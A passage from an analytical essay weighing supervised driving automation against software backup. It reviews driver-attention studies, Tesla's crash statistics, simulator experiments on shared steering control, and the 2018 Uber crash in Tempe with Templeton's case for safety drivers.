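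The split by trust is also less convincing because drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a bag while waiting for the car to brake has an obvious reason to report having trusted it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. Being on a test track with a safety driver in the back seat may also have made people feel that nothing serious could happen.

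Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, instead manipulated drivers' expectations before the event. They put 96 people in an Infiniti with its steering assistance set to high or low capability, and trained them to expect either high or low capability, independently of the setting. On public roads, those who expected high capability were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of the car's actual capability.

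The participants then drove on a test track, where some suddenly came upon a slow vehicle. Several left the braking to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Neither training nor capability affected how quickly people responded to the surprise events. Afterwards, participants spent more time with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so a single bad experience can restore some attention, at least for a while.

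### Autopilot drivers who took over in time

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT judged supervisors much more favourably. They filmed people using Autopilot, Tesla's supervised automation, on their own trips. The drivers covered 323,384 miles in total, according to Slashdot's summary of the results, *MIT Study*. They used Autopilot for 34.8% of that distance, or about 112,500 miles.

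The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and classed 8,729 of them as "tricky situations", meaning they could in theory have led to a crash. Several people viewed each tricky situation until they agreed on whether the driver had reacted in time. They found no late or missed responses.

Fridman and colleagues measured what they call *functional vigilance*, which includes noticing hazards and choosing when to let the automation drive and when to take over. This is a reasonable standard, and in some ways better than counting glances, because a driver who looks at the scenery on an empty motorway and takes over before the roadworks is supervising well. In 90.6% of the tricky situations, the driver acted before the problem developed, and in 4.5% they responded promptly once it had. The remaining 4.9% fell into neither category.

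The 4.5%, or about 390 cases, are the most similar to the Volvo test. None of them included a late response. If the cases had been independent, the true rate of late responses would probably be below about 1%, compared with a crash rate of 28% on the test track. They weren't independent, because the same drivers appear many times, but the gap is large enough that it still needs an explanation.

Part of it may come from the study's sample, which was drawn from disengagements. If a driver never noticed a hazard and no crash followed, Autopilot stayed on and the event didn't enter the sample. A missed hazard could also have led to a crash, but the dataset contained none. The method could therefore find drivers who reacted late, but not those who never reacted and avoided a crash by luck.

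The drivers were also unusual. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, whose writer acknowledges past friction with Fridman, describes how MIT recruited them. Some borrowed MIT's cars after checks of their criminal and driving records and more training than a buyer usually gets. Others were Tesla owners, recruited partly through online forums, who may have wanted to make Autopilot look good on camera. Fridman and colleagues warned that the sample lacked high-risk groups such as teenagers and that problems might develop over longer periods.

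They also suggested that Autopilot's imperfections might have helped keep its users vigilant. This is plausible because drivers met one tricky situation for every 13 miles on Autopilot, or about every 12 minutes at 65 mph. Many of these may not have involved a mistake by Autopilot, but they gave drivers regular practice in taking over. Volvo's participants had half an hour in which nothing went wrong. Both results would follow if drivers stay ready to take over only when they have to do so often.

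*Naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions*, a larger American study published by NHTSA, also found little evidence of problems. It followed 120 drivers over 216,585 miles. They generally behaved like active supervisors, and how much they used the automation had no statistical relationship with how often they had crashes or near-crashes. But the study recorded only 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in risk.

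### How habits change

Studies that film drivers over several weeks can show whether their attention declines as they get used to the automation. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 Boston-area commuters Volvo S90s with the Pilot Assist system for four weeks each. They recorded how often the drivers did things that take both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. Two software updates during the project split the drivers into three groups. The first update kept the automated steering on more continuously, and the second made the warnings more insistent.

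| Share of time spent on such activities | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before both updates | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B, between the updates | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C, after both updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it. This looks like growing complacency, but the figures are based on very little driving. In those two weeks, Group A used Pilot Assist for one hour and Group B for only 0.6 hours. Group B's 24.7% distraction rate therefore amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming.

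Group C's results are more informative because its drivers used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours. From the start, they were distracted about twice as much with Pilot Assist as without it, and this ratio barely changed. They had the most developed software, but they also drove more, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, so the study can't show that better software made them less attentive. Drivers may also have saved distractions such as drinking coffee for stretches of road where Pilot Assist was working well, which is less dangerous than being distracted at random.

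Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, watched 14 people who had never used partial automation drive a borrowed Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. The car issued an alert when it didn't sense the small turning forces of a hand on the wheel. From the first week to the fourth, initial alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, while escalated alerts fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

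The drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the alerts got unpleasant. Over the month, the share of time around initial alerts with no hands on the wheel grew by 33 percentage points, and off-road glances by 9 points. By the fourth week, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. In 126 cases, they silenced the alert by moving the wheel with something other than their hands, such as a knee. Much like Bainbridge's operators with their logs, they met the requirement without doing the watching it was supposed to ensure.

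Experienced users seem to relax as soon as they turn the automation on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, found that they looked down and at the centre screen more, and drove hands-free more, immediately after they switched Autopilot on. Boredom that builds up during a trip can't explain such an immediate change, which looks more like a habit the owners had already formed. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* examined 290 occasions when drivers turned Autopilot off in non-critical situations, and found that their glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on.

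Supervised automation also introduces an error that can't occur without it. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, filmed 12 people driving a Tesla on public roads for about 40 minutes each. Four at some point believed Autopilot was on when it was off. One tried to switch it on, failed, and let go of the wheel anyway, so neither the person nor the software was steering. Multiplying the driver's miss rate by the software's would not predict this, because a single misunderstanding disables both layers at once. The drivers were new to the car and the researchers kept prompting them to switch between modes, so the error is probably less common among owners.

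### Newer evidence and Tesla's crash figures

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compares supervising with manual driving, which Volvo's experiments did not do. Drivers faced the same kinds of hazard in both conditions. When supervising with their hands off the wheel, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. Most people driving manually acted before the hazard had fully developed. This is good evidence that supervising delays drivers' responses, although a later response can still succeed.

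Tesla's crash figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, seem to suggest the opposite. FSD also handles city streets and junctions while the driver watches. Electrek reports Tesla's claim of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's figures for driving by hand, with and without "active safety", which covers automatic emergency braking and similar features.

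| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) on | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, without active safety | 855,000 |
| US average, all vehicles | 660,000 |

Tesla's headline comparison makes FSD look eight times as safe as the US average, but the average American car is older than a Tesla and less likely to have AEB, and government crash data come from different kinds of records than Tesla's. Tesla acknowledges that its US average depends on assumptions, including an estimate of how many crashes go unreported, and that errors could make it too high or too low. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that the claims have too many flaws to support any useful conclusion.

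The second row is a much better comparison for choosing between the two designs, because it describes people driving with software backing them up. FSD is still 2.4 times as good, but the two aren't used in the same conditions, because drivers choose when to turn FSD on and can take over when the road gets difficult. This weakens the evidence for supervised automation.

In the earlier invented example, one situation in ten was hard, and a driver with a software backstop crashed at a rate of 0.0065. If only 3.5% of situations were hard, the same driver and backstop would crash at a rate of 0.0026, 2.5 times lower. A difference in when people use the system could therefore produce all of Tesla's advantage, even if supervision were no safer in any given situation. The published totals are not enough to tell whether it does.

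The European figures have the same weakness. Thai (2026) reports Tesla's claim that cars using FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manually driven ones over 65 million kilometres in five EU countries. With a different baseline, Tesla's software can look worse than human drivers. Fortune (2026) compared 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, over roughly 800,000 miles, with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers. By that measure, the robotaxis crashed four times as often. But they work in a city and may have to report bumps that a private driver would ignore, so this comparison is no fairer than the one with the US average.

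IIHS (2024), an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

### Does attention fall as the software improves?

Premise 4 is that a supervisor's attention falls as the software improves. There is fairly good evidence, from several cars and from both simulated and real roads, that people attend less when they supervise than when they drive. The MIT study doesn't contradict this, since drivers can look away more often and still take over in time. There is also some evidence that attention falls with experience, mostly from Mueller and colleagues, who studied only 14 people in one model of car.

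The claim about improving software has much less support. Russell and colleagues changed the car's capability directly and found no effect on response times, although their participants had only a few hours with it. In the Boston study, the most distracted drivers had the newest software, but the groups differed in too many other ways to show that the software was the cause. The contrast between Volvo's drivers and MIT's fits the premise well, but it compares a staged emergency on a test track with everyday driving, so it only suggests that reliability made the difference.

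Even if the premise is right, Tesla's crash rates could keep falling, as long as drivers' misses increase more slowly than the software's misses decrease. Group C in Boston spent roughly twice as much time distracted with Pilot Assist as without it. If their misses also roughly doubled, the increase would stay below the break-even point of 3.1 in the invented example. The driver and software together would still be safer than the driver alone, but less safe than the same driver with software as the backup.

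That calculation probably overstates how well supervision works, because it counts only the misses that come from looking away. The Volvo drivers who hit the object while watching it would have looked fully attentive at that moment on any of the cameras in these studies. Premise 4 would describe them better if it referred to readiness to act instead of attention. A simple measure of readiness is how many people never respond to a hazard.

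## A simulator study that compared the two designs directly

In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested both designs in one experiment and counted how many people never responded to a hazard. Some participants supervised automation, some drove with software as a backup, and some drove an ordinary car. The supervisors failed to respond to almost a third of the hazards. The drivers with software backup responded to nearly all of them but crashed often.

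### Two obstacles in under three minutes

The researchers randomly assigned 91 university students to seven groups and analysed the results of 89. Each student took one drive of about 2 minutes 45 seconds in a desktop simulator with a gaming wheel. During the drive, a laptop to one side showed a number every few seconds, and the student had to enter it after it disappeared. A correct answer earned a point and any other result lost one. The researchers did not tell the students whether to prioritise the driving or the numbers.

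A fallen tree blocked the lane after about a minute, and a stalled motorcycle blocked it after about two minutes. At the automation's speed of 70 km/h, a driver had about five seconds to respond to the tree and about two seconds to respond to the motorcycle. The researchers programmed the automation to drive into both without warning.

Two groups supervised the automation, one with a hand on the wheel and one with hands off. Four groups drove for themselves with different versions of the backup, and the last group had no automation.

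Cameras under the screen tracked the students' eyes. The system classed a driver as distracted after 3 seconds of looking away from the road, and as attentive again after 4 seconds of looking at it. (The researchers had planned on 1.5 and 2 seconds, but both times doubled because they halved the eye tracker's frame rate to cope with lag without adjusting the thresholds, which were counted in frames.) For two of the groups, distraction alone switched on the backup, which steered to the middle of the lane and gradually slowed the car. For the other two, the software also had to predict a conflict, meaning that the car would leave the road within roughly 20 metres or hit another road user within roughly 100 metres. In each pair, one group had a dashboard display that showed when the backup was on. The researchers led the other group to believe that they were driving an ordinary car.

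The supervisors did not respond to 16 of 52 hazards (31%). The drivers with backup failed to notice, or did not try to avoid, 3 of 102 (3%). The supervisors were visually distracted for 75% of the drive, compared with 54% for the drivers with backup.

Of the 13 supervisors with their hands off the wheel, 10 did nothing about the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who had a hand on the wheel. Two people in each group did nothing about the motorcycle, so 10 of the 16 missing responses came from the hands-off group at the tree. That group probably did better at the motorcycle because they had learned from hitting the tree, but few real drivers would have that experience a minute before an emergency.

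The benefit of a hand on the wheel is surprising, since Volvo found none on its test track. The difference may come partly from how responses were measured. Cabrall and colleagues counted any steering or braking between an obstacle's appearance and the impact, and a hand already on the wheel can move it slightly by accident. They also suggest that some students hesitated because they weren't sure what they were allowed to do.

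### Why drivers with backup crashed

| | Hazards | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Backup triggered by eyes alone | 52 | 12 (23%) |
| Backup triggered by eyes and a predicted conflict | 50 | 33 (66%) |
| Ordinary driving | 24 | 0 |

Together, the backup groups hit 45 of 102 obstacles (44%). Cabrall and colleagues attribute 19 of these collisions to drivers who were trying to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control from the software. They attribute another 18 to integration faults, in which the system left a distracted driver in control or kept control from an attentive one. In three more (3% of obstacles), the driver wasn't trying to avoid the obstacle. For the remaining five, the researchers did not observe whether the driver was aware of it. If none of those five drivers had noticed the obstacle, the 3% would rise to 8%, still far below 31%.

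Cabrall and colleagues treat the 37 explained collisions as artefacts because complacency did not cause them. That is reasonable for studying whether backup makes people complacent, but much less so for judging which design is safer, since a driver who sees a tree and can't steer around it has crashed because of the backup.

The timing made such crashes likely. If the backup was on and the driver looked up the moment the tree appeared, control came back four seconds later, about one second before impact at 70 km/h. That is barely enough time for a sharp swerve, and hard braking would have needed 1.4 seconds. With the motorcycle, control would have come back two seconds after the crash. With the two-second delay the researchers had planned, the driver would have had three seconds at the tree but still none at the motorcycle. The software was in control at the moment of contact in 30 of the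 45 collisions, and the driver was looking at the screen in 33.

The backup triggered by eyes alone may have done better because it slowed the car more often, which gave drivers more time. The slowing may also have kept some drivers from reaching the motorcycle. Drivers with this backup had covered 1,937 metres on average when the measurements ended, but a car travelling steadily at 70 km/h would have met the motorcycle after about 2,300 metres. If some drivers never reached it, there were fewer than 102 encounters and the collision rate was higher than 44%.

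### Two rates that measure different things

The researchers measured the 31% and the 3% differently, although both sound like the share of hazards that people ignored. For supervisors, they looked for any steering or braking in the recorded data. They could not do this for the backup groups, because people who are driving are always steering, and the data don't show which movements were meant for the obstacle. Instead, they relied on an experimenter's notes about drivers who collided.

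A supervisor who grabbed the wheel too late and hit the tree therefore counted as having responded, and this error could be common. A driver with backup who never noticed the tree but happened to avoid it did not count as having ignored it, though this error is probably rare.

Comparing collisions would be fairer, but Cabrall and colleagues reported only responses for the supervisors. The automation drove into every obstacle the supervisors ignored, so they must have hit at least 16 of the 52, or 31%. Drivers with backup had a collision rate of 44%. The supervisors' rate could be higher or lower than that, so the experiment cannot show which design led to fewer crashes.

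The study also could not have shown how many crashes a backup prevents, because the researchers had made the software miss both obstacles. People could see these obstacles easily enough that ordinary drivers avoided all 24, although they were distracted 53% of the time. But the backup took over when drivers looked away, and then neither the driver nor the software could detect what was ahead. In the notation used earlier, $s(x) = 1$ for both obstacles, so joint failure was as likely as the driver's own failure. The backup could prevent a collision only by slowing the car, and it could cause one by keeping control of the steering.

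Programmed software failures test human supervision more fairly than they test software backup. A supervisor is needed only when the software errs, so an experiment has to make it err to measure how well people supervise. When the software is the backup, programmed failures test only the cases in which it is useless. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of rear-end crashes, so an experiment that compares the two designs would need some hazards that the software detects and a distracted driver does not.

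### Attention with a backup that often drives

The distraction figures are the study's best evidence, since the researchers measured distraction the same way in every group. Drivers with backup were distracted about as much as ordinary drivers (54% and 53%), and supervisors were distracted far more (75%). Scores on the number task were also much higher under supervision (74%) than with backup (36%) or in ordinary driving (44%). This supports premise 1, that people who keep driving keep paying attention, at least compared with people who supervise.

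The study is weaker evidence for premise 3, which concerns a backstop that rarely acts. The backup controlled the car 56% of the time when distraction alone triggered it, and 17% of the time when both distraction and a predicted conflict were required. The backup also slowed the car when it took over, so drivers who kept looking away made less progress. That gave them a reason to watch the road that AEB does not provide.

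Cabrall and colleagues also report that backup significantly reduced the share of time drivers spent off the road, from 7% in ordinary driving to 4%. However, their test gives a p-value of 0.068, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

*Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied on a backup they knew about. In it, 31 people drove a simulator while repeatedly changing a CD. In one condition, software took over the steering whenever they looked away for more than 1.5 seconds, for a total of 22% of the drive. The participants had read how this worked and had practised with it for three minutes. They looked away from the road more than when they steered unaided, and they did slightly better at changing the CD. Their largest drift from the middle of the lane still fell, from a median of 2.49 metres to 1.67.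 Relying on the software did them no harm because the road had no obstacles or other traffic and the automated steering never failed.

### Hiding the backup from the driver

Cabrall and colleagues reasoned that people can't easily misuse a system they don't know is there. A driver who believes nothing will catch a mistake has no reason to look away from the road for longer.

Hiding the backup made no detectable difference to distraction or collisions. Drivers who could see its status were distracted 53% of the time and hit 23 of 50 obstacles, while those who could not were distracted 55% of the time and hit 22 of 52. But with about 25 people in each group, the data can't rule out that showing the status raised distraction by around six percentage points. The drives also lasted under three minutes, so they are weak evidence about overreliance in a car that someone has owned for a year. An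 owner would probably discover a hidden backup long before then, because the car would steer itself whenever the driver looked away.

Secrecy would also make it harder for drivers to respond sensibly when the software steps in. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, told 24 people that a simulated car could override them, then had it brake and steer to avoid a police car at a junction. Most of those who heard only a beep kept pressing the accelerator throughout. Some of those who heard a spoken explanation let go when it began, but then weren't sure when they could drive again. Nearly everyone wanted the system in their own car, and 23 of the 24 wanted a warning before it took over, though an emergency may not leave time for one. Drivers who had never heard of the system would probably fare worse than these participants, who knew about it.

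### Who should win a struggle for the wheel

The 19 drivers who couldn't regain control raise a problem for any backup that steers. A startled driver who can easily overrule the backup may spoil a correct manoeuvre, but if the driver can't overrule it, nobody can correct a wrong one.

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) measured this trade-off with 48 people in a simulator. The participants steered by hand at 60 km/h until a pedestrian, a deer or a vehicle moved into the lane about a second ahead, and the software swerved around it. The software steered only in emergencies, so it was a true software backstop. In one group, the driver's steering had no effect during the swerve. In the other two, the driver could push against the motor, which was strong for one group and weak for the other. After eight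 correct swerves per person, the software failed, either by doing nothing about an obstacle or by steering into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Collisions | Software swerved correctly | Software did nothing | Software steered into traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver had no control | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Strong motor | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Weak motor | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

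The differences when the software did nothing could be due to chance, but those in the other two columns probably aren't. Drivers with more control caused more crashes when the software was right and prevented more crashes when it steered them into traffic.

The best choice therefore depends on how often the software is wrong. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) applied these results to 1,000 emergencies in which the software steers correctly 99% of the time and into traffic the other 1%. They expected 10 collisions if the driver had no control, 55 with the strong motor and 228 with the weak one.

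That calculation is too favourable to the software. In the experiment, the dangerous swerves happened when the road was clear, and cars spend nearly all their time on clear roads, so even very reliable software could produce many false swerves for each real emergency. With just one false swerve per real emergency, the expected number of collisions per 1,000 interventions, based on the same data, would be 500 with no driver control, 461 with the strong motor and 301 with the weak one. A backup that steers needs an extremely low rate of false alarms before it is safe to take away the driver's control.

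### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Cabrall and colleagues with a more realistic simulator, longer drives or hazards that the software can detect. Most later work compares different ways of combining a driver and software within one design.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people overtook traffic in a simulator while the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and gave no warning. In some drives, the person and the software steered together, each feeling the other's force through the wheel. In others, the software steered alone until the person turned the wheel hard enough to take over. People responded sooner and came less close to a collision when they steered together with the software. The researchers timed responses differently in the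 two modes, which may explain part of the first result but not the second. Both modes were supervised automation, so the experiment does not compare supervision with a software backstop. But it suggests that supervisors respond better when they have to keep steering, which is the reasoning behind premise 1.

Toyota's research cars could allow a better comparison. Toyota Research Institute has developed Guardian, which backs up a human driver, and Chauffeur, which drives by itself, with the same sensors and cameras. With a human supervisor in the Chauffeur car, researchers could present the same hazards to both designs without changing the technology. They would still have to decide how a driver regains control. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes a demonstration in which Guardian took over from an unaware driver and later offered to return control. A driver who looks up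 and sees a tree five seconds ahead may need control before Guardian offers it.

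## The 2018 Uber crash: a supervising operator and a disabled emergency brake

No experiment has yet tested both designs on the same realistic hazard. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, offers a partial substitute, because cameras filmed what the human supervisor did and Volvo later simulated what its emergency braking would have done. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

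### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 72 km/h on a dry road with street lighting. Its radar detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in 29 metres.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected her | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
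| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; holds off braking | Looking down |
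| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed her walking across the road, and treated her as a new object. Without that history, it predicted her path from how objects of that class usually move. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

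Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second if avoiding a collision required very hard or very sudden braking. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it still could not prevent the collision after the delay, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

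In Tempe, the delay took up one second of the last 1.2 before impact. Braking instantly at 7 metres per second squared for all 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 30. Because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, the figure would have been nearer 50. The delay made one layer depend on the other by design. When the software recognised a hazard too late, it waited for the operator, who by then had almost no time either.

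### An operator who was looking at a phone

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no activity.

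Four days later, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see her from 194 metres. The test overstates how far away a driver would normally notice a pedestrian, since this driver was going 8 km/h and knew what to look for. The NTSB allowed for a driver who noticed Herzberg only after leaving a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

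The crash is therefore weak evidence for a shared blind spot. Herzberg was hard for the software to classify, but an attentive person could probably have seen her in time. The software's failure on this hazard also did not make the operator look away, since she had been doing so on and off throughout the trip. The two errors may well have been strictly independent, but the operator was still a weak backup, because someone who looks down a third of the time will often be looking down when the software fails, whatever the hazard.

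The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it seldom fails. That would support premise 4, that a supervisor's attention falls as the software improves. But we cannot tell from one operator whether the automation caused the distraction, and some people watch videos while driving by hand. Still, she was not the only Uber operator to use a phone. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the cabin video unless someone reported a problem.

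### Why the Volvo's own brakes did not intervene

The XC90 came with automatic emergency braking (AEB) that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove the car, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake controller also had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both requested braking.

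Uber's software would not brake to soften a crash it could not prevent, as Volvo's AEB would, so switching AEB off left the test car without that protection. Someone driving the same car by hand that night would have had AEB as a backup.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. With no help from a driver, AEB slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. It issued a warning 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it.

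On this hazard, the human supervisor failed and the software backstop would apparently have succeeded. The main weakness in that comparison is that Volvo assumed the sensors worked ideally. The simulation tested whether AEB had enough time to brake, but not whether it would have recognised a woman in dark clothes pushing a bicycle at night. Uber's software also had enough time, but failed to recognise her.

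The timing was also tight. When the simulated braking began, the car had about 26 metres left and needed about 21 to stop under full braking on that road, so a further delay of a quarter of a second would have used up the difference. The simulated results also look slightly better than the system's stated limits would allow. The system was designed to avoid or soften pedestrian crashes at speeds up to 43 mph (69 km/h) and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph (45 km/h). The car was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the braking would have started, and the largest reduction would have left it at about 25 km/h, rather than below 16 km/h as in the simulations.

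A physical test by the British organisation Thatcham Research is more convincing. Thatcham drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Even a perfect reconstruction would have a selection problem, since people are studying this hazard only because the supervisor missed it. When an operator sees a jaywalker and brakes, nobody investigates whether AEB would have missed that person. Uber's operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and they presumably handled nearly all of them. The evidence indicates that AEB would probably have helped in Tempe, but it cannot show that AEB misses fewer hazards than a human supervisor.

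### Templeton's case for safety drivers

Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018), written soon after the crash, defends testing prototypes on public roads with a professional supervisor, called a *safety driver*. Templeton accepts that such testing puts the public at risk, as letting teenagers learn to drive does, but argues that the risk is tolerable if the car and safety driver together are about as safe as an ordinary driver.

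Templeton expects the errors of the car and the safety driver to be "reasonably independent events", in which case a company could multiply their failure rates. Suppose a safety driver misses one in every 1,000 times the car needs help. If the car needs help every 13 miles, as Uber's reportedly did, the pair fails once every 13,000 miles. If it needs help every 80,000 miles, a figure Google once reported, the pair fails once every 80 million miles.

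Templeton adds that the errors might be somewhat negatively correlated, since the car is more likely to have trouble in complex scenes, where people pay more attention. This is plausible at a crowded junction, but a scene can be hard for software without looking complex to a person. The Uber operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She looked away longest, for 26.5 seconds, on the same section of road during the previous lap. If people relax where the road looks easy, and the software sometimes fails there for reasons they can't see, the correlation could be positive.

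Templeton also gives an important qualification: as the car gets better, safety drivers become more complacent and their performance drops. This could create a "valley of danger", in which software is good enough to make even professionals complacent but not good enough to drive unsupervised. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise argue that supervision can become harder as software matures. With invented miss rates, the valley might look like this:

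| Software needs help every | Safety driver misses | Pair fails every |
|---|---|---|
| 13 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 130,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 50,000 miles |
| 80,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 400,000 miles |

The middle row is the most dangerous because the safety driver's miss rate has risen 200-fold while the software's failures have become only about 77 times rarer.

Uber's crash doesn't fit the valley neatly. Its software needed help every 13 miles, which puts it at the poor end of the range, where frequent interventions should keep people alert, as they may have done in MIT's Autopilot study. The Uber operator had taken over 19 minutes before the crash, three seconds after the software alerted her that it was disengaging. Frequent practice evidently doesn't keep everyone watching, and a prompt response to an alert doesn't predict what a person will do without one.

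Human drivers kill a pedestrian about once every 600 million miles, by Templeton's benchmark. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if every trip was a full loop. Uber's total mileage was higher because it also tested elsewhere, and one death can't establish a rate. Still, a death after so few miles makes it hard to believe that Uber's cars and operators together were as safe as ordinary drivers.

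### Two people in the car

One of Templeton's remedies is a second crew member, who mostly monitors the software but also looks at the road fairly often. The pair can take turns resting their eyes for a few seconds, and company makes the work less boring.

Suppose one operator alone misses 10% of the software's failures. If a second operator is equally attentive and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But each may watch less because the other is there:

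| Each operator misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 32% | 10% |

If relying on each other doubles each operator's misses, the pair misses four times as many failures as multiplying their original miss rates would predict, though still fewer than one person alone. If it roughly triples them, the pair does no better than one person alone. A shared distraction also raises the pair's miss rate. If a conversation makes both operators miss 5% of failures, and each independently misses 10% of the rest, the pair misses about 6%, compared with 1% without the conversation.

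Experiments suggest that this loss can be large. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people checked the automation of a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. People who worked alone fully checked 112 of 144 cases on average. Those who believed they shared the job with a partner checked only 85 each, and together each pair covered 125. Two independent people, each checking as much as those who worked alone, would have covered about 137, so the pairs achieved about half of the expected gain over one person working alone. With so few participants, that gain was not statistically significant.

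Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to indicate. But accountability may help. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who worked in pairs and expected only a team evaluation each found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, which eliminated the benefit of the second person. When people in pairs expected individual feedback, each performed about as well as someone working alone, so the pair had an advantage over one person.

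Working one after the other may also be safer than working at the same time. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found that two people who inspected the same images in turn detected more targets than one person, even when the second person saw the first one's marks and spent less time searching. A car crew can't use this method because both people have to catch the hazard as it happens.

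In one respect, a car crew should do better than the pairs in the chemical-plant experiment, who sat behind dividers, because a passenger can see that the driver is watching television and object. The second person may therefore help mainly by keeping the driver attentive, which is a form of dependence that improves safety.

Uber gave up this protection about five months before the crash. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road from the driver's seat while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. This let Uber put more cars on the road, but the driver now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

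### Supervision after the crash

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A camera system monitored the person in the driver's seat. If that person looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

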